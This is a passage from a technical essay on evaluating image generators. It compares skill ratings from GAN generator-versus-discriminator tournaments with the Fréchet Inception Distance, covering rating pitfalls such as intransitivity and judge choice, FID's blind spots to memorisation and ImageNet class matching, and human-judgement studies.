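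Im and colleagues gave no threshold for how close the test ratio must be to 1, and they named winners at test ratios of 0.79 and 1.28. In the second case, the sample ratio was 1.001, which is nearly a tie. *Generative Multi-Adversarial Networks* (2016) extended the contest to GANs with several discriminators each.

GAM can only partly assess other kinds of generator, by using a GAN's discriminator to judge their images. In one such test, the digits generated by a model called DRAW looked very good to Im and colleagues, but the discriminator of one of their GANs classified only 10.6% of them as real. They suspected that DRAW's training objective makes images smoother, which people find attractive, but misses other statistical properties of handwriting. A discriminator may therefore reject images for flaws that people don't notice or mind.

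A GAM contest between two models ends in a win, a loss or a tie. When *CapsuleGAN* (2018) used GAM, the new model beat a conventional GAN on MNIST and tied with it on CIFAR-10, but these results don't show how far apart the models were or how either would do against a third. A skill rating provides estimates of both. It also works when the discriminators differ in strength, whereas GAM counts such a contest as a tie.

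### When win rate misleads

The simplest summary of a tournament is the tournament win rate, a generator's average win rate over all the discriminators it met. That works if everyone meets the same opponents. Consider a small tournament with three generators and two judges, in which only C has met both:

| Generator | Against the weak judge | Against the strong judge | Win rate | Bradley–Terry rating, with C at 0 |
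|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | – | 60% | 70 |
| B | – | 45% | 45% | 112 |
| C | 50% | 30% | 40% | 0 |

By win rate, A is clearly the best. The ratings follow from inverting the Elo formula, which turns a win rate p into a lead of 400 log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points:

1. C wins half its images against the weak judge, so the weak judge's rating is also 0.
2. C wins 30% against the strong judge. That is a deficit of 147 points, so the strong judge stands at 147.
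3. A wins 60% against the weak judge and is therefore 70 points above it, at 70.
4. B wins 45% against the strong judge and is 35 points below it, at 112.

B's rating is 42 points higher than A's. The ratings also predict that, in the matches that weren't played, B would win 66% against the weak judge and A only 39% against the strong one. Over the full schedule, B would win 55% of its matches and A 50%, so A had the higher win rate only because its opponent was easier.

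A gap of 42 points is small, though, and it depends on a chain of four estimates linking A to B. If each percentage came from 100 images, the standard error of the gap would be about 72 points, too large to conclude much from the result. The 95% interval would exclude zero only with around 1,100 or more images per pairing.

Because ratings account for opponents' strength, a tournament can also leave out matches. A full tournament of N generators and N discriminators needs N² matches, but chess players get good ratings without all playing each other. Olsson and colleagues tried leaving out matches between checkpoints of a single GAN, but didn't work out in general which matches are safe to omit.

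### Ratings belong to a pool, and sometimes to an order

Adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction, so a rating of 1700 does not by itself mean that a generator is good or bad. It also does not mean that the generator is better than one rated 1600 in a different tournament with other judges.

Skill ratings are awkward to publish because nobody can add a new GAN to an existing tournament without the saved models. If the tournament has N generators and N discriminators, rating the new GAN may take up to 2N matches, N for its generator and N for its discriminator. The old matches don't need to be rerun, because the old ratings already summarise them.

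Elo ratings also depend on the order of the matches. Suppose two players start at 1500, K is 32, and they play each other twice, winning once each. The winner of the first match goes up to 1516 and the loser down to 1484. The second result is then a slight upset, so it moves the ratings by 17.5 points instead of 16. The player who won first finishes at 1498.5 and the other at 1501.5, although their records are identical.

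A difference of three points doesn't matter, but in a long series the latest results always count for more than the early ones. This is sensible for chess players, whose recent games better reflect their present strength, but the order of matches between saved models is just an accident of scheduling. *PsychePass* (2026) gives this sensitivity to order as a reason for fitting Bradley–Terry to all results at once, which removes the effect. Glicko lies in between. It updates in batches, as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes, so the order within a rating period has no effect.

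### When strength is not a single number

All three methods rate every player on a single scale, which cannot represent rock-paper-scissors. If each pair plays equally often, rock, paper and scissors get identical ratings, and the methods predict a 50% chance of winning in every match, even though every outcome is certain.

Worse, the ratings then depend on which players meet. In a milder version of rock-paper-scissors, each player beats its victim 75% of the time. If rock and paper never meet, the results put rock 191 points above scissors and scissors 191 points above paper. Rock's 382-point lead over paper implies that it would win 90% of their matches, but it would actually win 25%.

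Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that this problem is general. If the true win probabilities don't fit on a single scale, there are always at least two schedules that lead to different final ratings. Any fixed schedule that connects all the players still gives unique final ratings, but what those ratings mean depends on the schedule.

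The tournament of A, B and C has the same weakness. Its four pairings form a chain, so whatever the results are, some set of ratings fits them perfectly. Detecting that the model is wrong would require results from the missing matches.

Generators don't play each other, so a conflict between them arises when judges disagree about which is better. A single scale can't represent this, because it requires the better generator to do better against every judge. Suppose one generator makes blurry images and another makes grainy ones, and one judge is good at spotting grain and the other at spotting blur. The blurry generator wins 45% of its matches against the grain-spotter and 10% against the blur-spotter, while the grainy generator wins 10% and 45%. Their ratings are equal, but adding two more copies of the grain-spotter puts the blurry generator 157 points ahead, even though it hasn't changed.

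Balduzzi and colleagues warned that copies of a beaten opponent inflate a rating. If a single scale accurately described the players, extra copies would only make the ratings more precise. The problem could arise here because Olsson and colleagues took 20 discriminators from each training run, and neighbouring checkpoints may well share blind spots.

The GAM results may contain a cycle. Im and colleagues used a generator that draws its images in several steps, and compared versions with 5, 7 and 9 steps. By their rule, 5 steps beat 7 (a sample ratio of 0.94), 7 beat 9 (0.95), and 9 beat 5 (1.07). I wouldn't rely much on this, because all three ratios are close enough to 1 that the differences could be noise. They also named the 7-step version the winner, which doesn't fit the first ratio.

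Even without cycles, the ratings can put players in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, describe a case with three players in which the first is slightly favored against both others, while the second almost always beats the third. If the slight favorite wins 55% of the time and the strong favorite 95%, the second player ends up rated about 77 points above the first, despite losing to it more often than not. This happens because Elo assumes that rating gaps add up, so that the first player's odds against the third follow from the first's odds against the second and the second's against the third.

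Matches between generators and discriminators usually violate this assumption. A player that submits real photographs wins 50% against every discriminator, but Elo's formula allows that only if all the discriminators are equally strong. Suppose a weak discriminator guesses at random, so that a poor generator also wins 50% against it, while a strong discriminator holds the poor generator to 5%. Bradley–Terry correctly rates the photographs above the poor generator, by 179 points. But it predicts that the photographs win 63% against the weak discriminator and 37% against the strong one, when both figures are 50%. Near the top of such a tournament, the order of the ratings is therefore more reliable than the differences between them.

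### Methods that allow for cycles

One remedy is to give players more than one number. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed multidimensional Elo (mElo), which in its simplest form adds two numbers a and b to each player's rating r:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j)}}$$

The added term must change sign when i and j swap places, and it does. But the term for i against k need not equal the sum of the terms for i against j and j against k. For example, if we use a and b as coordinates and place rock, paper and scissors at equal distances around a circle, the term gives each one an advantage over the next one around the circle.

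They tested this on win rates among eight Go programs. Three of the programs form a cycle: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, a version with a policy network, and an older program called Zen.

| Match | Observed | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

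mElo gets all three winners right, while Elo gets only one. mElo was bound to fit better because it uses three numbers per player instead of one, but the tradeoff is that it no longer yields a complete ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that someone can still manipulate mElo by adding copies of players.

Nash averaging, from the same paper by Balduzzi and colleagues, corrects for the copies. It finds a mixture of players that no opponent can beat on average, and rates each player by its results against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture contains a third of each. If someone enters scissors twice, each copy gets a sixth and no rating changes. Likewise, the three grain-spotters would share the weight of one, and the blurry and grainy generators would have equal ratings again.

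This method has drawbacks too. Balduzzi and colleagues admit that it takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to care more about some opponents than others. The mixture can also shift abruptly after a small change in the results. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* argues that the final ratings may depend on only a few tasks, even when there is plenty of data on the others.

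Nash averaging works only for contests between two sides where one side's gain is the other's loss. That covers a generator against a discriminator, but a generator that takes prompts may do well on some kinds and badly on others. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players and applies it to language models, with the prompt as a third player. Under this method, submitting many near-identical prompts that suit a model cannot raise its rating.

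## Where the two measures disagree: hard cases and the 2018 tournaments

In a tournament, a discriminator judges one image at a time, while the Fréchet distance depends only on the mean and covariance of features across a whole set of images. One can therefore easily invent generators that do well on one measure and terribly on the other. The measures disagree less on trained generators. When Olsson and colleagues applied both to the same models in 2018, the two rankings mostly agreed, and the worst failures of skill rating came from stranger inputs, such as photographs covered in black rectangles.

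### A generator that repeats one image

Suppose a generator has collapsed and always produces the same convincing photograph of a seven. Each discriminator will classify it as real every time or as fake every time. If every discriminator also mistakes 20% of real photographs for fakes, the generator's win rate is (1 + 0.2)/2, or 60%, against those that accept the seven and 10% against those that reject it. A player that submits real photographs wins 50% of the time. The generator's rating therefore depends on how many discriminators accept one picture. If more than 80% of the discriminators accept it, the generator has a higher average win rate than real photographs.

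This doesn't work with the Fréchet distance. Identical images have no variance, so Σg is zero and the formula reduces to

$$FD = |\mu_r - g|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$$

where g is the list of features of the repeated photograph. Even if those features happened to equal the average of the reference set, the distance would still be Tr(Σr), the total variance of the real features. For a photograph picked at random from the reference set, the first term is also Tr(Σr) on average, so the expected distance is twice the total variance.

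On CIFAR-10, a single repeated image would have an FID of at least about 190, roughly ten times that of a fresh sample of real images. This estimate is based on Chen's measurements. Chen took the Inception features of 2,500 real images and multiplied every deviation from the mean by a factor c, which made the set less varied when c was below 1. Compared with another 2,500 real images, the set had an FID of 19.50 at c = 1 and 19.43 at c = 0.9. Rescaling changes the FID to roughly T(1 + c²) − 2cK, where T is the total variance of either set and K is the trace of the matrix square root. Solving for T gives about 190, which is the minimum FID for a set with no variation.

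The same figures also show that FID can miss a loss of variety when it is computed from too few images. With unlimited images, shrinking the variety by a tenth would have raised the FID by about 1.9, but with 2,500 images it made the FID slightly better. In another experiment, Chen checked how often a statistical test based on FID detected a change with only 200 images per set. The test detected the change 93% of the time when two of the ten classes were missing, but only 8% of the time when every feature varied 5% less than it should, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

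Chen also trained a small neural network to tell the two sets apart using the same kind of features. It detected the missing classes only 15% of the time. This network was not a GAN discriminator, and 200 images is very little training data. Still, the result is consistent with a general problem with scoring images one at a time. Every image from the remaining eight classes is a good one, so a single image gives little evidence that other classes are missing.

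### A generator that returns its training images

A generator that outputs random photographs from its training set does well on both measures. The discriminators were trained on the same photographs, labelled as real, and a discriminator that has partly memorised them may accept them more often than new photographs. This would push the generator's win rate above 50% in matches where the real batch is new. The Fréchet distance doesn't detect copying either, and using new photographs as the reference set barely helps, because their mean and covariance are nearly the same as those of the copied photographs.

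Borji's seven properties of a good GAN measure include the ability to expose trivial models, such as one that memorises the training set. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) reports an experiment in which both the Inception Score and FID rated the memorised training set above a GAN.

That paper's alternative, the CNN divergence, gave the memorised set a worse score than the GAN. Computing it involves training a new network, the critic, to separate the generator's images from real ones. The critic has an advantage over the discriminators in a tournament because it trains against the generator it evaluates, so it can learn to recognise photographs that the generator repeats. But this may not be a dependable remedy. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) tested neural net divergence, the broader family of such measures, and found that it isn't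 robust to memorisation either. The test compared the training set and a larger set of generated images with a separate set of real images. The extra images should improve the result for a good generator, but not for one that only repeats its training images.

Generators also copy training images in practice. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) describes a large competition between generators. Almost all the entries that the organisers removed were designed to memorise the training set, probably because their makers knew this leads to a good FID. Among 500 legitimate models, the correlation between FID and the distance from generated images to the nearest training image was above 0.95. The paper concludes that models with a better FID memorise more, even when their makers don't intend it.

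The striking correlation doesn't quite prove that the generator copies its training images. Blurry or distorted images are far from every photograph, whether or not it is in the training set. As a generator improves, its images move closer to photographs in general, so the distance to the nearest training image would shrink even without copying. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the generated images are closer to the training photographs than to an equal number of new ones.

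### Images that match only in mean and covariance

The feature that is always +1 or −1 has a Fréchet distance of zero from a bell curve with the same mean and variance. More generally, Chen proved that for every reference set whose features vary at all, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, and so a Fréchet distance of zero.

Matching the mean and covariance of real images also produces a low FID with finite samples. Chen adjusted 2,500 artificial feature vectors with a two-peaked distribution until their mean and covariance equalled those of a CIFAR-10 reference sample. Their FID was 0.003, while fresh real images scored 19.5. Chen also repeated on CIFAR-10 the earlier experiment in which images of visual noise were optimised to match ImageNet statistics. The optimised images got an FID of 31.1, compared with 76.0 for real ones.

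A discriminator works directly on pixels, so matching the Inception statistics does not by itself lead it to accept an image. It would most likely reject Chen's images, since the discriminators of Olsson and colleagues were extremely sensitive to noise. This is only a prediction, because the images were never tested on GAN discriminators.

### Images unlike anything in training

Skill rating has a harder time with images that resemble neither the real ones nor the fakes a discriminator knows. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best possible discriminator against a given generator outputs

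$$D(x) = \frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where p_r and p_g are the probability densities of real and generated images at x. If neither the real data nor that generator would ever produce x, both densities are zero and the formula has no value. The output then depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The Fréchet distance will usually increase, provided the strange images have strange features, because they pull the mean and covariance away from those of the reference set.

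Olsson and colleagues tested this by distorting real SVHN photographs in six ways, at nine strengths each. They used discriminators from three GANs trained on SVHN to judge the images.

| Distortion | Effect on the skill rating |
|---|---|
| Darkening | Falls as the image gets darker |
| Lightening | Falls as the image gets lighter, but less than with darkening |
| Gaussian blur | Changes little |
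| Gaussian noise | Extremely low at weak and medium strengths, slightly higher at strong ones |
| Salt and pepper noise | Same as Gaussian noise |
| Black rectangles | Only a mild penalty, even when they cover most or all of the image |

The weak response to blur may be reasonable, since many SVHN photographs are blurry to begin with. Olsson and colleagues plausibly suggested that the discriminators treated noise harshly because generators often produce noisy images early in training, so the discriminators had learned to look for noise. But they couldn't explain why medium noise was rated worse than strong noise.

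The rectangles are the most worrying result. A completely black image contains no digit, yet its rating was only slightly lower than that of a merely lightened photograph. Olsson and colleagues suggested tentatively that sharp edges are more typical of real photographs than of fakes. By contrast, when Heusel and colleagues distorted photographs of faces, FID got worse with every increase in noise, blur or rectangle size. The two experiments used different photographs, so they aren't directly comparable, but FID looks like the safer measure for obvious damage.

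### Ratings within one training run

In the simplest of their main 2018 experiments, Olsson and colleagues trained a DCGAN, a common GAN design built from convolutional layers, on SVHN. They saved 20 checkpoints each of the generator and discriminator, with slightly more from early in training, and matched each generator against each discriminator using batches of 64 images. For comparison, they computed a classifier score and a Fréchet distance from 10,000 samples. For both, they replaced Inception with a network trained to classify SVHN digits.

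Tournament win rate and skill rating tracked training progress about as well as the classifier score. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because sorting the checkpoints by iteration number alone would have ranked most of them correctly.

One version of the tournament left out matches between checkpoints from distant points in training. Win rate then performed poorly, but skill rating still put the generators in a sensible order. Win rate probably failed because early generators faced only early discriminators, which are easy to fool, while late generators faced only late ones. Skill rating could account for this difference because neighbouring checkpoints still shared some opponents.

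Both versions have a built-in bias. All the discriminators come from the same training run, so a later generator has trained against all the earlier ones and may beat them partly because it learned their particular weaknesses. Its rating would then rise even if its images had stopped improving. Comparing the ratings with another measure of quality would show whether this happens.

### Drawings of apples

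Olsson and colleagues made such a comparison with a DCGAN trained on 70,000 hand-drawn apples from QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. Line drawings are very different from photographs, and the researchers wanted to know how well the measures would work without a suitable feature network. They again used the SVHN classifier, which had been trained only on house numbers.

Judged by eye, the drawings kept improving throughout training. The classifier score was useless because it was highest at iteration 0, before any training, and then fell unevenly. The Fréchet distance improved until iteration 1,300 and then levelled off, while skill rating continued to rise.

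This is the paper's best evidence that discriminators can detect improvements that a Fréchet distance misses. However, the discriminators had trained on apple drawings, while the feature network had trained on house numbers. The result shows that discriminators from the right domain can beat features from the wrong one, but not that skill rating would have beaten FID with Inception features, let alone a Fréchet distance with features learned from sketches. And since the rating came from a single training run, it might have kept rising even if the drawings had not improved.

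### Six models in one tournament

The largest tournament compared six models trained on SVHN. Olsson and colleagues identified the models by short labels to discourage readers from judging whole methods by the result, since they had not tried to tune each model for its best performance.

- **1** was an ordinary DCGAN.
- **2** was a GAN whose generator tries to match the average features of real images inside the discriminator.
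- **3** was a Wasserstein GAN, which uses a different training objective.
- **4-cond** received the digit label as an extra input to both networks.
- **5-cond** had a discriminator that sorted images into eleven categories, the ten digits and "fake".
- **6-auto** was PixelCNN++, the only model that wasn't a GAN.

Each GAN trained for 200,000 steps and contributed 20 generator checkpoints, while 6-auto contributed one. A further player submitted real photographs. The judges were the discriminators of 1, 2 and 3, with 20 checkpoints each. These are the final scores:

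| Player | Skill rating | Classifier score | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1532 | 8.09 | 3.03 |
| 5-cond | 1530 | 8.86 | 12.28 |
| 4-cond | 1528 | 7.57 | 10.72 |
| 1 | 1528 | 6.52 | 11.86 |
| 6-auto | 1519 | 5.46 | 19.10 |
| 3 | 1508 | 5.87 | 20.61 |
| 2 | 1487 | 5.60 | 23.13 |

Skill rating and Fréchet distance mostly agree on how the six models rank. Both put models 6-auto, 3 and 2 in the last three places, in that order, and the rank correlation is about 0.81. They disagree about model 5-cond, which ranks first by skill rating but third by Fréchet distance, behind models 4-cond and 1.

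5-cond gets a higher classifier score than even real photographs. This may be because its discriminator had to recognise digits, which rewarded the generator for making digits that are easy to classify. Real photographs of house numbers are often less clear.

Olsson and colleagues thought skill rating gave the most convincing order, based on their own impression of the samples. They called this judgement anecdotal, but it is the only evidence for choosing between the measures. They did not report a blind comparison by human raters. Judging by eye, they considered it equally defensible to rank 6-auto above or below 2 and 3, because its images were more often blurry, those of 2 and 3 were more often wobbly, and the share of clear digits was similar.

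The disagreement about 5-cond also involves small differences. Two rating points change the expected win rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. If each match used 64 generated and 64 real images, as in the tournament with a single GAN, the 60 discriminators made 7,680 judgements per generator, which gives each win rate a standard error of up to 0.6 percentage points, or about 4 rating points. The order of 5-cond, 4-cond and 1 could therefore easily be due to chance. The differences in Fréchet distance are also small, especially the 0.42 between 1 and 5-cond.

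The tournament computed its Fréchet distance from features of the SVHN classifier, whereas FID uses Inception features, so strictly speaking it didn't test FID. It also used 10,000 samples, where Heusel and colleagues had used 50,000. Ordinary FID might have done worse, since a network trained on house numbers is arguably better suited to judging them, but we can't tell from these results.

### How the ratings depend on the discriminators

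Only three of the six models supplied judges, since 4-cond and 5-cond entered only their generators and 6-auto had no discriminator. So a third of the judges that models 1, 2 and 3 each faced had been trained against that model's own generator, while the other three models faced no such judges. Olsson and colleagues didn't correct for this, and it is hard to say which models it favoured. A discriminator has learned the typical flaws of its own generator, but the generator has also learned to exploit the discriminator. The model 5-cond might have rated highly partly because no judge had been trained to spot its flaws.

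The choice of discriminators greatly affected the gap between real and generated images. In the main tournament, real photographs were only 2 points ahead of the best generator and 45 ahead of the worst. In an earlier version of the experiment, Olsson and colleagues used discriminators with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using the other images in the batch, and trained them without adding noise to their inputs. Real photographs scored 1738 and the best generator scored 1610, a lead of 128 points.

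Most of the generators had also changed between the two versions, because they had trained against different discriminators. The exception is PixelCNN++, which trains without one. Its classifier score was almost the same both times, 5.27 and 5.46, but its skill rating was 170 points below that of the real photographs in the earlier tournament and only 13 below in the main one. In a direct match between two players, a 170-point gap would mean that the stronger one wins 73% of the time, and a 13-point gap would mean 52%. The rating gap is therefore a poor measure of how far a generator is from real photographs unless one knows who the judges were.

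In the earlier version, 5-cond ranked fifth of the seven generators, with a rating of 1461. That version used a different 5-cond generator, so the two results don't contradict each other, but first place in the main tournament should not count as evidence for the 5-cond design.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that the discriminators in the main tournament were less discerning because of the added noise, not the change in normalisation, but they didn't test the two changes separately. They noted that leaving out any one discriminator makes little difference when there are 20 to 60 of them, but might matter a lot in a small tournament. Leaving out a whole training run would be a bigger change.

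### When a generator becomes too good for its judges

A different problem arises once a generator has mastered its task. Olsson and colleagues studied this using a toy task without images, in which the generator had to reproduce a 50-dimensional Gaussian distribution, including all the correlations. The generator succeeded by iteration 8,000. After that, discriminators from the same run were no longer useful for judging generators, even the much worse ones from earlier in training.

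Once real and generated samples look the same, a discriminator has no difference left to detect, and its training data no longer includes the bad samples it used to reject. Its weights can then drift until it no longer recognises those samples, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Olsson and colleagues remedied this with the Chekhov GAN, which trains each network against several past versions of its opponent. They used ten past versions, sampled from all of training up to that point. The Chekhov GAN's discriminators could still judge old generators after their own generator had become nearly perfect. Olsson and colleagues then used these discriminators to rate the ordinary GAN's generators. They measured each generator's true quality by the average error in its covariance matrix. The new ratings matched this measure more closely than the original discriminators' ratings did.

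On this task, a Fréchet distance computed directly on the samples would have needed no such repair. The data are Gaussian, so the mean and covariance describe them completely, and true quality was itself measured as an error in the covariance. The task does illustrate a risk for real images, though, and that risk grows as generators improve. When a very good generator is rated using only the discriminators from its own training, those discriminators may have stopped working, and the ratings alone won't necessarily reveal it. Olsson and colleagues advised checking the full table of match results for anomalies and warned against trusting the method blindly.

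### Later evidence

No later study seems to have compared both discriminator tournaments and FID with the choices of human raters who didn't know which model made each image, though several have tested parts of this comparison.

*Using Skill Rating as Fitness on the Evolution of GANs* (Costa, Lourenço and colleagues, 2020) is the closest successor to the 2018 tournaments. It uses COEGAN, a method that keeps a population of ten generators and ten discriminators, mutates their architectures, and selects the best for the next round. COEGAN normally selects generators by FID, but Costa and colleagues used Glicko-2 ratings from matches between every generator and every discriminator.

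The correlation between the best FID and the corresponding skill rating was −0.8 over 50 rounds on SVHN and −0.96 over 30 rounds on MNIST. Because lower FID is better, a negative correlation means the two measures agree. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both measures improve as training goes on, and any two quantities that improve over time will be correlated. New networks also inherited their parent's rating, and the method kept selecting highly rated networks, so lucky results alone could accumulate over successive rounds and raise the best rating.

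Costa and colleagues did find disagreements on SVHN, where skill rating sometimes overestimated bad generators. Their final FIDs, averaged over five runs, were as follows:

| Method on SVHN | FID of the best generator |
|---|---|
| COEGAN, selecting by FID | 111.7 ± 22.1 |
| Fixed architecture based on DCGAN | 119.0 ± 10.1 |
| COEGAN, selecting by skill rating | 135.1 ± 9.8 |
| Random search | 148.9 ± 30.7 |

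Selecting by FID has an advantage when FID is also the final test, and the intervals overlap. When Costa and colleagues trained for longer, samples from the best generators seemed similar in quality with either selection method, though the study had no human raters. The main benefit of skill rating was that it needed only 64 samples per match and no external network, while FID needed 2,048 samples and a pass through Inception.

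With one generator and one discriminator, the fixed architecture allowed only one match per round, and the generator's rating fell during training. Glickman recommends at least 10 to 15 games per rating period, so one match was too few to produce a meaningful rating.

In *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training*, Im, Ma and colleagues (2018) did include human judges, but held no tournament. They used the objectives of several kinds of GAN as measures of quality. For most of these, they trained a new critic to separate a generator's images from the training images, then checked how well the critic did on test images. They asked three volunteers to compare sets of images, and reported that their measures reflected human perception better than existing ones, including FID.

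This supports the idea that a trained judge can be better than fixed features. But three volunteers is a very small panel, and the comparison didn't use standard FID. On MNIST the features came from a logistic regression, a much simpler model than Inception, and on CIFAR-10 they came from a residual network.

Im and colleagues also tested whether a critic favours generators trained with the same objective, and found that it didn't. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, for example, the least-squares GAN came first even when the critic used the Wasserstein GAN's objective. This makes it somewhat less likely that shared training objectives distorted the six-model tournament. But a fresh critic hasn't previously trained against any of the generators, so the finding can't rule out a bias from discriminators judging the generators they trained against.

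In a larger comparison of FID with human judgment, *HYPE* (2019) measured how convincing people found the images from several face generators. It computed FID in the standard way, from 50,000 generated and 50,000 real images. The rank correlation with human judgment was −0.029 for FID and −0.609 for KID, where −1 would be perfect agreement. For precision, which measures only fidelity, it was 0.657, where +1 would be perfect. None of these correlations differed significantly from zero, but the p-values imply that there were only about six generators, so the study could have missed even a fairly strong relationship. It did not test any discriminators as measures, so it gives a reason to doubt FID but no reason to think that skill rating would have done better.

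## How the feature network changes what FID sees

In *HYPE*, FID had almost no correlation with how convincing people found generated faces. One likely reason is that the Inception network never had to learn what a face looks like. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include seat belts, bow ties and oboes, but no "face" or "person". The network was trained only to tell these classes apart, so its features, and therefore FID, may miss things that people notice at once.

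Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, gave further reasons for doubt. Only one linear layer separates the features from the class scores, so the features correspond almost directly to ImageNet classes. ImageNet classifiers also rely more on texture than on shape, so natural-looking skin may count for more than an ear in the right place. FID also averages each feature over the whole image, which discards its position. Feature spaces known to match human judgements of similarity keep the positions, which is partly why they have about 6 million dimensions rather than FID's 2,048.

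### Which parts of an image affect FID

FID is defined only for sets of images, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues needed an indirect way to find which parts of a single image affect it. They computed the means and covariances for 50,000 real and 49,999 generated images, then added one more generated image and calculated how much small changes in that image's features would change the FID. Before the final averaging, each Inception feature is an 8-by-8 grid of responses covering the image, so they could trace the influence back to particular regions and draw it as a heatmap.

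For StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, trained on the 70,000 face photographs in FFHQ, the heatmaps showed that the regions with the most influence on FID usually lay outside the face. These regions contained the object that matched Inception's top ImageNet prediction, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. An average over 50,000 images gave the same result. For pictures of cats, the heatmaps concentrated much more on the animal because ImageNet has several cat classes, but a washbasin in the background could still have some influence.

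The heatmaps were checked by splitting the pixels of each image into an important and an unimportant half and adding noise to one half at a time. As expected, noise in the important half raised FID more.

### Lowering FID without better images

If FID depends so heavily on ImageNet classes, it should be possible to lower it by matching the classes alone. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this by changing only which of the generator's images were used to compute FID, leaving the generator and the images themselves unchanged.

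In the first test, they recorded Inception's top class for each of 50,000 real photographs and picked generated images so that each class came up equally often in both sets. If Inception labelled 300 of the real faces "seat belt", for example, they included 300 generated faces with that label. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70.

The second test was more ambitious. They generated 250,000 candidate images, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to make the FID of the weighted set as low as possible. Then they drew 50,000 images, using the weights as probabilities. This brought the FID down to 1.78. As a control, they also computed Fréchet distances with three networks that had played no part in choosing the images:

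| Feature network, tested on faces | Random images | Top class matched | Weights optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11.3%) | 1.78 (−66.4%) |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | 6.11 | 5.59 (−8.5%) | 3.85 (−37.0%) |
| SwAV, trained on ImageNet without labels | 1.42 | 1.41 (−0.7%) | 1.24 (−12.7%) |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 2.76 | 2.74 (−0.7%) | 2.64 (−4.3%) |

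The networks use different scales, so only the percentages are comparable between rows.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found no clear improvement in the images, even though FID had fallen by two thirds, which would normally count as a breakthrough and be easy to see. Images with the largest weights had visible flaws about as often as those with the smallest. The distance based on CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, hardly changed. On four other datasets, FID fell by 42–72%, while the CLIP distance fell by 5–11%.

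Strictly speaking, the selected images did resemble the reference set more closely, for instance in how many of them contained something like a seat belt, so some improvement in FID was justified. But the improvement was too large, because hardly anyone who wants better faces would give up much for a more accurate number of seat belts.

A third experiment showed that matching only a few classes per image is enough to lower FID. It reduced each image to a list of its N most likely classes, without the probabilities, and optimised the weights to match these lists between the real and generated sets. FID dropped quickly even for small N and levelled off slightly above 1.78, while the CLIP distance stayed almost constant. The effect was much weaker when the lists used N classes from the middle of Inception's ranking instead of the top.

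These experiments also help to show whether CMMD agreed with people because of its network or its distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed two kernel distances on Inception features for their reweighted faces, KID and one that used a Gaussian kernel, as CMMD does. Both fell by about 88%, even though the weights had been chosen to lower FID. A better distance did not prevent the drop when the features came from Inception, so the network is the more likely reason for CMMD's agreement with people.

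### A GAN whose discriminator knew ImageNet

Nobody selects images this way in practice, but a generator may learn to match ImageNet classes by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses features from a network trained to classify ImageNet. It trains quickly and reaches a very low FID, but a discriminator sensitive to ImageNet classes may lead its generator to reproduce them, whether or not this improves the images.

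Sauer and colleagues, who introduced this kind of GAN in 2021, had found in a human preference study that its faces tended to be worse and less diverse than StyleGAN2's, despite its impressive FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then compared versions of the two generators with roughly equal FID and similar coverage of the real images. The faces from Projected FastGAN had many more distortions. With CLIP features, StyleGAN2's Fréchet distance was about 40% lower, which agrees with the human study.

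Lucic and colleagues reported earlier that the choice of feature network changes the scale of the distance but barely affects the ranking of generators. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think this probably holds only when the networks are ImageNet classifiers.

They still consider FID reliable for following a single training run, detecting failures, or tuning the settings of one design. Their support for the first use is conversations with people who had together trained more than 10,000 generators, which is useful experience but not a controlled test. FID is most likely to mislead when comparing two very different designs, because one may happen to reproduce the ImageNet classes better.

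### Human judgements of 41 generators

Measuring how often this leads to a wrong ranking requires a larger study. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) studied 41 generators, collected 100,000 images from most of them, and asked people to tell generated images from real photographs. Thirteen of the generators were for CIFAR-10, 11 for ImageNet, nine for FFHQ and eight for LSUN-Bedroom, a dataset of bedroom photographs.

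The study had 1,036 paid participants, who gave more than 207,000 answers. Each participant dealt with only one generator and went through the following steps:

1. They read instructions, which explained that exactly half of the images would be real.
2. They practised on 40 images and learned after each answer whether they had been right.
3. They judged 100 real and 100 generated images in random order, one at a time, with no time limit and again with feedback.

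At least 25 people judged each generator. The human error rate is the share of the 200 images that they got wrong, and it would be about 50% for a generator whose images nobody could tell from photographs.

The human error rate is the same quantity as a generator's win rate in the tournaments of Olsson and colleagues, with people in place of discriminators. It counts mistakes on both real and generated images. For example, participants took 32.3% of the images from LDM, a diffusion model, for real ImageNet photographs and 29.4% of the real photographs for fakes, which gives an error rate of 30.9%. Every generator faced a similar group of people, so the rates need no correction for the strength of the judges, and skill ratings would put the generators in the same order.

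The error rate on real images also depended on the generator, although the photographs came from the same pool of 2,000. When people had to distinguish ImageNet photographs from images by BigGAN, an older GAN, they mistook 15.5% of the photographs for generated images. With the most convincing diffusion model, they mistook 32.9%, apparently because convincing fakes make people more suspicious of real photographs.

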